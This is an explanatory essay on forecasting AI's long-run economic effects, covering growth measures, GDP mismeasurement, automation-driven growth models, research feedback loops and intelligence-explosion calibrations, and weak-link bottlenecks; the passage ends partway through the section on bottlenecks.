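# Forecasting AI's long-run economic effects when the path is not smooth

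## What a growth forecast says, and the shapes a path can take

Forecasts of AI's long-run economic effects estimate how much larger an economy will become, or how much faster it will grow, as machines take over work that people do now. Economists, AI researchers, investors and central banks all produce them. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists published estimates of the extra growth that range from under 0.1 to about 30 percentage points a year. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about what AI will do, but some of it arises because forecasters use "growth" for different measures over different periods.

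The larger forecasts usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do. In a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined it as AI that could readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed humans at that work. Both terms cover only cognitive work, so a forecast that starts from AGI still needs an assumption about robots to account for physical work.

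### The measures

Real GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Real GDP per person is that value divided by the population. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' real GDP, which equals the world's population times average income. It has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, according to Davidson's 2021 essay for Open Philanthropy. It is still growing at about that pace, and the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) thinks AI spending is keeping it there, as Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*. US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century, according to *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu, an AI researcher. Unlike the world figure, this one excludes population growth.

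Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. Suppose output grows 3 percent, capital 3 percent and labour 1 percent, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital then accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 points for TFP. A new data centre raises GDP in the year a company builds it, but raises TFP only if the economy then gets more out of its workers and machines. The lowest forecast in Cunningham's list, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is for TFP, and the highest is for gross world product, so the two cannot be compared directly. Higher TFP also attracts more capital, so output per worker eventually rises by more than TFP does. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply a TFP gain by about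 1.5 to get the long-run gain in output per worker.

Explosive growth usually means growth about ten times the recent norm. Davidson sets the threshold at 30 percent a year for gross world product, which would double it every two to three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) likewise write of an acceleration by about an order of magnitude, and compare it with the Industrial Revolution. Clancy and Besiroglu also specify a duration, requiring growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. The duration matters because an economy growing 20 percent a year is a fifth larger after one year but six times larger after ten. At 2 percent a year, sixfold growth would take about ninety years.

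Scoring a forecast later requires even more detail. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others agreed in August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The terms specify the official data series and count only humans as persons, in case statisticians ever add AI systems to the population. Measuring from the previous peak excludes growth that only recovers lost output. An economy that falls from 100 to 87 in a slump and then climbs to 101 within a year has grown 16 percent that year, but it is only 1 percent above its previous peak.

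A scenario describes what follows from stated assumptions, with no probability attached. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if something else happens first. Davidson estimated at least a 10 percent chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century, roughly by multiplying a better than 30 percent chance that human-level AI arrives in time by a better than one-in-three chance that growth explodes if it does. Someone could accept the one-in-three estimate but still disagree with the 10 percent because they have a different view of how likely human-level AI is to arrive in time.

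### Levels and growth rates

Growth rates mislead because small-looking percentages compound. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) points out that an economy growing at 7 percent a year doubles every decade. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) therefore advises forecasters to decide first how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and only then derive the growth rate. If output reaches M times its present level in T years, the equivalent steady annual rate is M^(1/T) − 1.

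To double in 15 years, an economy must grow 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the recent US rate. To grow tenfold in that time, it must grow 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that pace would make it a hundred times its present size. Moll and Imas add that growth will not jump overnight, and each slow year at the start raises the rate needed in the remaining years. The table shows these required rates for an economy that begins at 2 percent.

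| Level after 15 years | Steady rate | Rate for the last 10 years, after 5 years at 2% | Rate for the last 5 years, after 10 years at 2% | Level after 30 years at the steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.7% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 4 times |
| 5 times | 11.3% | 16.3% | 32.6% | 25 times |
| 10 times | 16.6% | 24.7% | 52.3% | 100 times |

Someone who expects the economy to grow tenfold in 15 years, with ordinary growth for the first five, must expect growth of about 25 percent a year for the next ten. Moll and Imas use this arithmetic to argue against double-digit growth. They bet that most people would give lower forecasts if asked about levels rather than growth rates, but they offer no survey to support this. The arithmetic shows how large a claim is, but whether the claim is true depends on the economics.

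The distinction also separates two kinds of benefit from a technology. An invention that makes the economy 10 percent more productive over ten years adds about 1 point to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb. Once everyone had one, output per hour stayed permanently higher, but its growth rate returned to what it had been. So "AI will add a point to growth" can mean that growth rises for a limited period or permanently, and over thirty years the two lead to very different levels of output.

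### The shapes of a path

For forecasting purposes, a path is non-linear if forecasters can't predict its later course from its early growth rate. The benchmark is steady exponential growth, which curves upward on an ordinary graph but can be extrapolated because its growth rate stays constant. Extrapolation fails in different ways for the other shapes.

- Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, as US output per person has done at about 2 percent.
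- Growth that is faster than exponential has a rising rate: by the estimates Davidson cites, the world economy took some 3,000 years to double ten thousand years ago and takes about 30 now.
- An S-curve starts slowly, steepens and flattens out, like the spread of the light bulb.
- A threshold path changes character when some condition comes to hold. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Cunningham summarises, wages collapse once automation has gone far enough to end the scarcity of labour.
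- A path can dip before it rises, as measured productivity does in the "productivity J-curve", when firms spend on reorganising before they see the benefit.
- A boom and bust overshoots and then falls back, as investment in British railways did in the 1840s.

Faster-than-exponential growth can, in theory, make output infinite in a finite time. If an economy takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, the doubling times add up to 40 years, and by then output would be infinite. Growth theorists call such a path an economic singularity. No real economy can complete it, so in practice the term means growth that keeps speeding up until something limits it.

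People also make claims about the shape of a path without giving dates. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, discusses AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff", which is roughly that gross world product doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, and "slow" here means only that the world gets some warning.

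Two imaginary economies show how little the early years can reveal. Both produce 100 in 2025 and 800 in 2045.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady economy | 100 | 111 | 123 | 137 | 152 | 168 | 283 | 476 | 800 |
| Stalling economy | 100 | 103 | 106 | 101 | 102 | 105 | 140 | 280 | 800 |

The steady economy grows 11 percent a year throughout. The stalling economy has two ordinary years, then a recession and a weak recovery, so its growth averages 1 percent a year to 2030. A forecaster who extended that average to 2045 would predict an output of 122, less than a sixth of the actual 800. Even a correct forecast of 800, made in 2025, would have overestimated output in 2030 by 60 percent if it assumed steady growth.

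### What GDP leaves out

All of this treats real GDP as a well-behaved quantity, like weight. That is nearly right over short periods but not over the spans that AI forecasts cover, because of how statisticians calculate real growth. They average the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by that good's share of spending. In an example from Trammell (2026), *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, a good takes 20 percent of spending, so 1 percent more of it adds 0.2 percent to the total.

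When the price of a good collapses, measured growth can depend heavily on which prices are used to value output. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* gives the example of an economy that starts with three units each of apples and brass, all priced at $1 a unit. Suppose a new technique raises brass output a hundredfold, to 300 units, and its price falls to one cent, while apple output and prices stay the same. At the old prices, total output rises from $6 to $303, about fiftyfold. At the new prices, it rises from $3.03 to $6, about twofold. Both calculations are valid. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used to value output at the prices of one fixed year, until falling computer prices made its growth estimates depend heavily on the year it chose. The bureau explained this in a 1995 article, which a reader quotes under Wentworth's essay. It now links each period to the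 next and takes the geometric mean of the two calculations, which gives tenfold growth in the apples and brass example.

AI is a more extreme case than brass. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates a US "AI GDP", the value that AI computation creates minus inputs such as electricity. In money terms, it rose sixfold, from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey then adjust for quality using the price of AI answers at a fixed level of benchmark performance, which fell by about 94 percent a year. With that adjustment, AI GDP rose by a factor of 744, to $31 trillion in 2023 dollars. That is about the size of the entire US economy and clearly more than anyone would have paid. They warn that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. They estimate that these quality gains could have added at most 2 percentage points to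 US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, and they do not claim that the mismeasurement is large enough yet to change the headline numbers materially.

Official statisticians cannot easily make such an adjustment. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, report that the US accounts have no product category for AI alone, although they distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, and that government agencies do not yet collect prices specific to AI products. Free services are another gap, because a chatbot with no price and no advertising brings in no revenue to count, however useful people find it. One proposed remedy, GDP-B, involves surveying people about how much money they would accept to give up a free product for a time. Better surveys of this kind could correct much of the mismeasurement caused by free and newly invented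 goods.

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues that a deeper problem would remain even with perfect data, because people shift their spending to new things as they get richer. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell 2025) gives an example with two goods. Output of the only existing good grows 2 percent a year until full automation arrives and makes a second good possible. For about 15 years, productivity in both grows 30 percent a year. People already have as much of the old good as they want, so all the extra capacity goes into the new one. After that, output of the old good doubles every year while output of the new one stays flat. But the old good now accounts for only one dollar in 67 of spending, so its 100 percent growth adds just 1.5 percent to GDP. Without the new good, measured growth would have reached 100 percent a year,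 even though everyone would have been worse off.

The example is contrived, and Trammell did not offer it as a strong reason to expect slow growth. In a reply to the post, Jess Riedel objected that the result comes almost entirely from the assumed tastes. Riedel argued that past advances also ran into satiated wants, that there is little reason to think AI's would do so differently, and that growth should be rapid as long as some people have projects without an upper limit, such as exploring other galaxies. This is a fair objection about the likely size of the effect, but measured growth still depends on what people come to want, which no growth model can derive from theory alone.

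A claim such as "GDP will be up 100 times" therefore means that a long chain of yearly averages, each weighted by what people were buying at the time, multiplies out to 100. Very different worlds could produce that total, and it does not imply 100 times as much food, housing, energy or medicine. Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well between countries in a given year, and between years in a given country. He expects it to fail when comparing one possible technological future with another, which a long-run AI forecast has to do. GDP is still a good measure of whether 2028 brings a recession, but a description of 2060 also needs other measures, such as energy use or life expectancy.

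### Capability, output, investment and returns

People discussing AI and the economy often conflate how capable AI becomes, how much output rises, how much companies invest and what investors earn. Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. These views are consistent because output depends on how widely people use AI and on the tasks it cannot yet do. As Clancy argues, industries where AI meets no obstacle may also shrink as a share of GDP as their products become cheap.

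Investment can rise long before output does. US investment in computing equipment has reached roughly $400 billion a year, nearly triple its 2023 level, but the measured effect on GDP growth has been modest, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Imports explain part of this, since statisticians subtract foreign-made equipment from GDP. Epoch AI attributes another part, about 0.3 points of growth, to the value that American firms create by designing chips which other companies make and sell abroad. Spending on new buildings and equipment also counts towards GDP when it happens, whether or not the project ever pays off. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they include this capital spending, and understate its wider effect on productivity. The AI spending that supports world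 growth this year is therefore little evidence yet of what the data centres will produce.

Rapid growth in AI output does not guarantee high returns for investors. When the price of a given quality of AI output falls by 94 percent in a year, a seller has to deliver nearly 17 times as much to keep its revenue level. Volumes have grown faster than that. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US output of AI answers, adjusted for quality, rose about 39-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on the computing behind it rose about 2.4-fold. Most of the improvement went to users as lower prices. The same thing happened with computer chips, whose output grew enormously for decades while the industry's share of GDP stayed modest. Investors' returns also depend on more than revenue, because costs come out of it and investors pay in advance for the growth they expect. Someone who buys shares at a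 price that assumes profits will triple can lose money if profits only double.

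## Growth theory: how automation could make growth accelerate

Economists usually explain steady growth of about 2 percent a year by two kinds of diminishing returns. Extra machines add less and less output because people have to operate them, and extra research adds less and less technology because people make the easy discoveries first. AI that could do the work people do alongside machines would weaken the first limit. If it could also do research, better technology would produce more researchers. Much of the theory of explosive growth concerns how strong these effects must be for growth to accelerate.

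### When machines can do the work

In the textbook model, output Y depends on technology A, capital K (machines, buildings and computers) and labour L:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is roughly capital's share of income, about one third. If a country doubles its machines without adding workers, wear and tear doubles but output rises by only 26 percent, because each worker has twice the equipment and no more time to use it. Eventually all savings go to replacing old machines, and growth per person then has to come from better technology.

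Better technology also leads to investment in more machines, so with a constant population, output's growth rate equals A's growth rate divided by (1 − α). If α is one third, the multiplier is 1.5, the same factor Aghion and Bunel use. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider the case where machines can do all the work and only natural resources remain in fixed supply. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, so capital's share could rise to about 95 percent and the multiplier to 20. The pace of invention that now produces growth of 2 percent a year would then produce about 27 percent.

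Whether capital can drive growth on its own depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Capital can do so if the elasticity is above one. According to the evidence Trammell and Korinek review, it is at or below one today, so scarce labour holds back output however many machines there are.

In the extreme case, machines can replace workers completely, including in making more machines. Suppose each machine produces output worth its own cost every year, people invest a quarter of all output in new machines, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows 20 percent a year without any new technology. If machines become twice as productive, it grows 45 percent a year. If their productivity keeps rising at a steady rate, the growth rate rises exponentially. Output then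 eventually outgrows any exponential with a fixed growth rate, although it always remains finite.

Automation could make growth accelerate even if machines don't get cheaper. If it is possible to build machines that do all human work, however expensive they are, ordinary growth will eventually push wages high enough to make them worth building. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point, whether or not economic data suggest that it is near. This is a threshold path, because growth can look normal until the machines become profitable.

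Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to reach 30 percent a year without technological progress. In their model, people save a fraction s of output and invest it in AI workers and other capital, and an AI worker must cost no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7). They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and the computing the human brain does, about 10^15 operations a second. That is low enough if people save 20 percent of output, which is in line with past saving in Western countries.

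The calculation depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. The $15,000 figure also leaves out robots, and the model ignores wear and tear. On the other hand, the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and AI software might come to need less computing than a brain does. The result therefore shows that explosive growth doesn't require an implausible saving rate, provided the software can match a brain's efficiency.

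The economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Some of this work is a bottleneck, meaning that growth cannot continue without more of it, and the rest is supplementary. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then becomes linear in computing power and labour, so each extra unit of computing power adds the same amount of output. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

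In this model, long-run growth is about as fast as the growth of computing power. Growth could be explosive, but the model has no built-in singularity. Growth could also start slowly, because computing power may at first be too small a part of the economy to make much difference. Suppose computing power accounts for 1 percent of output when the linear relationship begins, and grows 40 percent a year while everything else stays constant. Output grows 0.4 percent in the first year. Its growth rate is about 2 percent after five years, 9 percent after ten and 21 percent after fourteen, and it approaches 40 percent in the long run.

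### A one-off jump in output

AI could also cause a burst of very fast growth without raising the long-run rate. Erdil and Besiroglu list this as one of three drivers of explosive growth, along with a rapidly expanding AI workforce and the increasing returns from automating research.

In one example, many tasks contribute to output, with an elasticity of substitution of one half between them. AI makes nine tenths of the tasks so cheap that they no longer limit output. Workers move to the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. Output rises tenfold from that shift and another tenfold because the automated tasks no longer limit it, for a 100-fold increase in total.

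Whether this counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. A 100-fold rise over ten years is 58 percent a year, but over twenty years it is 26 percent, just short of the usual threshold. The example also assumes unlimited AI work on the automated tasks. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with every task automated. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They consider this argument for explosive growth weaker than the other two. Considering all three drivers and the counterarguments, they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, based on their own judgement rather than a model.

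### When machines also do the research

Many growth models describe research with an idea production function, which relates the speed of technological progress to the number of researchers and to what they have already discovered. The standard version comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which technology improves, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises unless the number of researchers grows.

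Economists call this a semi-endogenous model. Technology comes from research inside the model, but it can grow steadily in the long run only if the number of researchers keeps growing, which depends on a population growth rate the model takes as given. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that this ratio, the return to research, is about one third for the economy as a whole. At that value, research effort must rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate.

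If AI can do all the research but people are still essential to production, doubling technology roughly doubles both output and the machinery available for research. With a return to research of one third, however, research effort must rise eightfold to keep technology growing at the same rate, so the feedback loop weakens. Automating research then raises long-run technology growth only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. For growth to keep accelerating with a constant population, the return to research must be above one (λ > β).

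There could still be a large temporary surge in research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The computing power of those chips had been doubling every ten months. Even a temporary surge might lead to machines that can do the rest of the economy's work, which would speed up growth permanently.

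If AI automates production as well, the condition is easier to meet, because better technology yields more output, which pays for more machines, which produce more output and do more research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that this combination can cause a singularity even if people still have a part in both production and research. In Trammell and Korinek's notation, with ξ as the exponent on capital in the idea production function, growth keeps accelerating towards a finite date if

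ξ / (1 − α) > β

The left side is the strength of the feedback loop through machines, and the right side, β, is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, growth slows unless the population grows.

When AI does all the research, ξ equals λ, and the condition becomes λ/β + α > 1, which is the form Erdil and Besiroglu use for their increasing-returns argument. If the return to research (λ/β) is 0.32, capital's exponent in production (α) has to exceed 0.68. Today's exponent of about a third is much too low, but the 95 percent that machines could reach in the resource-limited economy is well above 0.68. On these figures, whether growth becomes explosive depends mainly on whether machines can do most of the work in production.

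A higher return to research would reduce the need to automate production, and the return seems to vary widely by field. Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips imply a return of about 5, if progress in chips does not depend on discoveries in other fields. Trammell and Korinek also infer a return above one for AI software, because the computing needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, so efficiency has grown a little faster than the number of researchers. Another study suggests that the whole-economy return of one third is too low for AI, because the average ability of human researchers has fallen as their numbers have grown, whereas a laboratory could run many copies of its best model. With that correction, the return is about three fifths.

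The semi-endogenous model is one explanation for a century of steady growth. Another possibility is that ideas haven't become harder to find, but research has to proceed in sequence, so extra researchers hardly help beyond some point. Automating research would then push growth towards a ceiling. It is hard to tell from historical data which explanation is right, because Bloom and colleagues could estimate the ratio λ/β but not whether λ and β are both high or both very low. AI might also raise the ceiling, since it can work as one large system, while human researchers work separately and exchange information slowly.

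### Feedback loops across the economy

The simplest feedback loop in AI research involves software. The amount of AI labour available equals the computing power devoted to research times the efficiency of the software. If researchers make AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that putting this into the idea production function, with computing power held constant, makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β), where A is now software efficiency. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, as in the economy-wide model. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that this describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself.

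*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector can speed up research in another. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, who then improve software. Higher output also pays for more research, creating an economic feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

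The exact threshold comes from a table of elasticities. Each elasticity is the percentage by which one stock, such as software or chips, improves faster when that stock or another rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates without limit if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of its combined strength, exceeds one. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either of two sectors speeds up its own progress by 0.6 percent and the other's by 0.5 percent. Each sector would slow down on its own because 0.6 is below one, but together they have an eigenvalue of 1.1, so both accelerate.

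In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. This produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The six-year forecast depends on the assumed automation, and the simulation doesn't predict when that automation will happen.

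Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Chip production has the best odds but would take effect more slowly because it needs factories. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop for a similar reason, although a single company can already use its growing revenue to buy more chips without waiting for GDP to rise.

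### How close the evidence comes to the threshold

Two calibrations from autumn 2026 use data to test whether the software loop could keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. Acceleration is harder under these conditions than when the economic loops also operate, so a software loop that is too weak on its own might still be strong enough in combination with the economic loops.

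The standard idea production function treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace any leading AI researcher. To address this weakness, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above one on both capability and efficiency.

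Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate draws on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated return for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That interval includes both a loop that soon dies out and one that accelerates quickly. The loop sustains itself in 49 percent of simulations that draw each parameter from its range. That share is zero when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its values and 85 percent when it is in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

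Cunningham and colleagues reach a more negative result for the present. Their condition for a self-sustaining loop multiplies three numbers: the return to research, the extra research effort from better AI, and the extra capability from more efficient algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5 index points. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point of capability makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

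Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey at Anthropic, whose engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was unclear, so the gain works out at about 9 percent a point. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they also list a survey by the AI evaluation group METR in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A smaller gain would put the true figure even further below 15 percent. But they think the benefit per point is rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

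The 15 percent threshold is uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. If inputs grew faster, the threshold would be higher. Inputs may have grown faster, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The estimates are too far apart to show whether the loop is above or below the threshold, but the evidence suggests that it is not far from it.

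Passing the threshold might not make the whole economy accelerate. AI could quickly get better at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change works, without getting much better at most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. The acceleration could also be temporary if AI improved one part of the research process until another part limited progress.

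### Why small errors move the date by decades

A single equation shows how much the date of a singularity depends on these parameters:

dA/dt = g × A^(1+e)

Let A start at 1 with an initial growth rate of g = 5 percent a year. The exponent e is the strength of the feedback minus the strength of diminishing returns (λ − β in the software model). If e is zero, growth stays at 5 percent. If e is positive, the growth rate rises as A increases, and if e is negative, it falls.

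The time A takes to rise by a small amount equals that amount divided by how fast A is rising at that point. Adding up these times from A = 1 to infinity gives the time until the blow-up date, which is the integral of 1/(g × A^(1+e)), or 1/(e × g) when e is positive. With g at 5 percent a year, the blow-up date is 20 years away if e is 1, 40 years away if e is 0.5, and 80 years away if e is 0.25.

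| Exponent e | A after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 19 years | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.99 | 2.35 | None |
| 0 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.59 | None |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.71 | 2.29 | 2.96 | Year 80 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 2.56 | 3.63 | Year 40 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 | Year 20 |

After five years, the economy whose output becomes infinite in year 20 is only 4 percent larger than the one that grows at 5 percent forever. Their average annual growth rates over those five years differ by less than a percentage point, a gap that one recession could hide. The difference is obvious by year 15, but an observer who waited until then for clear evidence in the output data would have only five years left.

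Estimates of the exponent are far too imprecise to predict when a blow-up would occur. In Tadepalli's model, the exponent e is proportional to the amount by which the lower of the two returns exceeds one. If that return is 1.14 instead of 1.07, e doubles and the blow-up comes in half the time, given the same initial growth rate. If it is 0.99, there is no blow-up. All three values are well inside the interval for efficiency.

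The equation also assumes that improvements feed back instantly, when in practice a laboratory has to design, train and test each new model before it can help to build the next. Ord shows that if each of these cycles takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so A can't become infinite by then, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential. A true singularity would require the length of each cycle to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

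Growth theory can show that explosive growth is possible under standard assumptions and identify the conditions it requires. It also shows that some popular arguments are incomplete. Fully automating AI research isn't enough to cause an explosion if the returns to research are too low, and ideas getting harder to find doesn't rule one out if the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough. But these models can't predict when an explosion would happen, because that depends on when machines become able to do the work or the research, which in turn depends on engineering, costs and regulation. Ordinary growth today is also weak evidence against an explosion that starts in AI research because, as Trammell and Korinek note, the theory implies that economic data would give little advance warning.

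## Growth theory: what could hold growth back

Most routes to explosive growth require machines to do nearly all the work in production, research or both. If people still have to do some of it, their part becomes a bottleneck, also called a weak link. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the disaster partly inspired economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of economic development.

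### The ceiling on output

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, and Y_i is the amount of task i that it performs. A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, combines them into total output Y:

Y = [average of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is close to zero, the tasks must be combined in nearly fixed proportions, so output roughly equals the amount of the scarcest one. If σ is one half, output behaves like the average speed of a journey in stages of equal length. Covering half the distance instantly only doubles the average speed, because the other half takes as long as before. If σ is one or more, an unlimited amount of one task is enough to make output infinite.

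Now suppose AI makes a share s of the tasks free, so that the economy can have as much of them as it likes. With σ below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for the free tasks fall to zero and the remaining tasks determine output. If each remaining task gets the same labour as before, output rises by a factor of (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). If the workers who did the free tasks move to the others, each remaining task gets 1/(1−s) times as much labour, and the two factors multiply to give

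highest possible output ÷ original output = (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

The first three columns of multiples in the table come from this formula. The last column shows growth when the elasticity is 0.5 and AI frees one more percentage point of the original tasks each year.

| Share of tasks free | Elasticity near 0 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Growth in the year that reaches this share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
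| 1% | 1.01 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 2% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 4% |
| 75% | 4 times | 7.2 times | 16 times | 8% |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 21% |
| 95% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times | 44% |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 300% |

Growth can stay slow for a long time and then surge without a sudden breakthrough in AI. In the last column, automation proceeds at a constant pace, yet growth starts at an ordinary 2 percent and is still only 4 percent after fifty years. It then surges because each newly automated task is a larger fraction of what people still do. At an elasticity of 0.5, every halving of the remaining tasks multiplies output by four. The first halving takes fifty years and the next takes twenty-five. In year 100, the last task is automated and the ceiling disappears.

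Some of the formula's assumptions make the ceiling too high. It assumes that AI supplies unlimited amounts of the work it automates, which never happens. It also assumes that displaced workers do the remaining tasks well, but a former accountant may be a poor electrician. And it leaves out land, energy and buildings, which could become bottlenecks. Other assumptions make the ceiling too low, namely that people never get better at the remaining tasks and that nobody redesigns production to need less of them.

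The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply the same logic to intelligence as a whole. They divide the economy into two sectors, one doing intelligent work and the other physical work, that depend on each other. However fast AI improves, the benefit of extra intelligence shrinks towards zero unless physical capacity grows too. For example, suppose the two sectors are equally important, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and physical work stays constant. Doubling intelligent work then raises output by 33 percent. A second doubling adds 20 percent and a third adds 11 percent, but output can never exceed twice its original level. The argument is therefore strongest if AI advances without robots that can do physical work.

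### Weak links in the US economy

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that automating intelligence could well make growth accelerate, but only once the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output, have been removed. Desktop computers today have about 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but their users are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but the work is still limited by how quickly a person can decide which matrix to invert.

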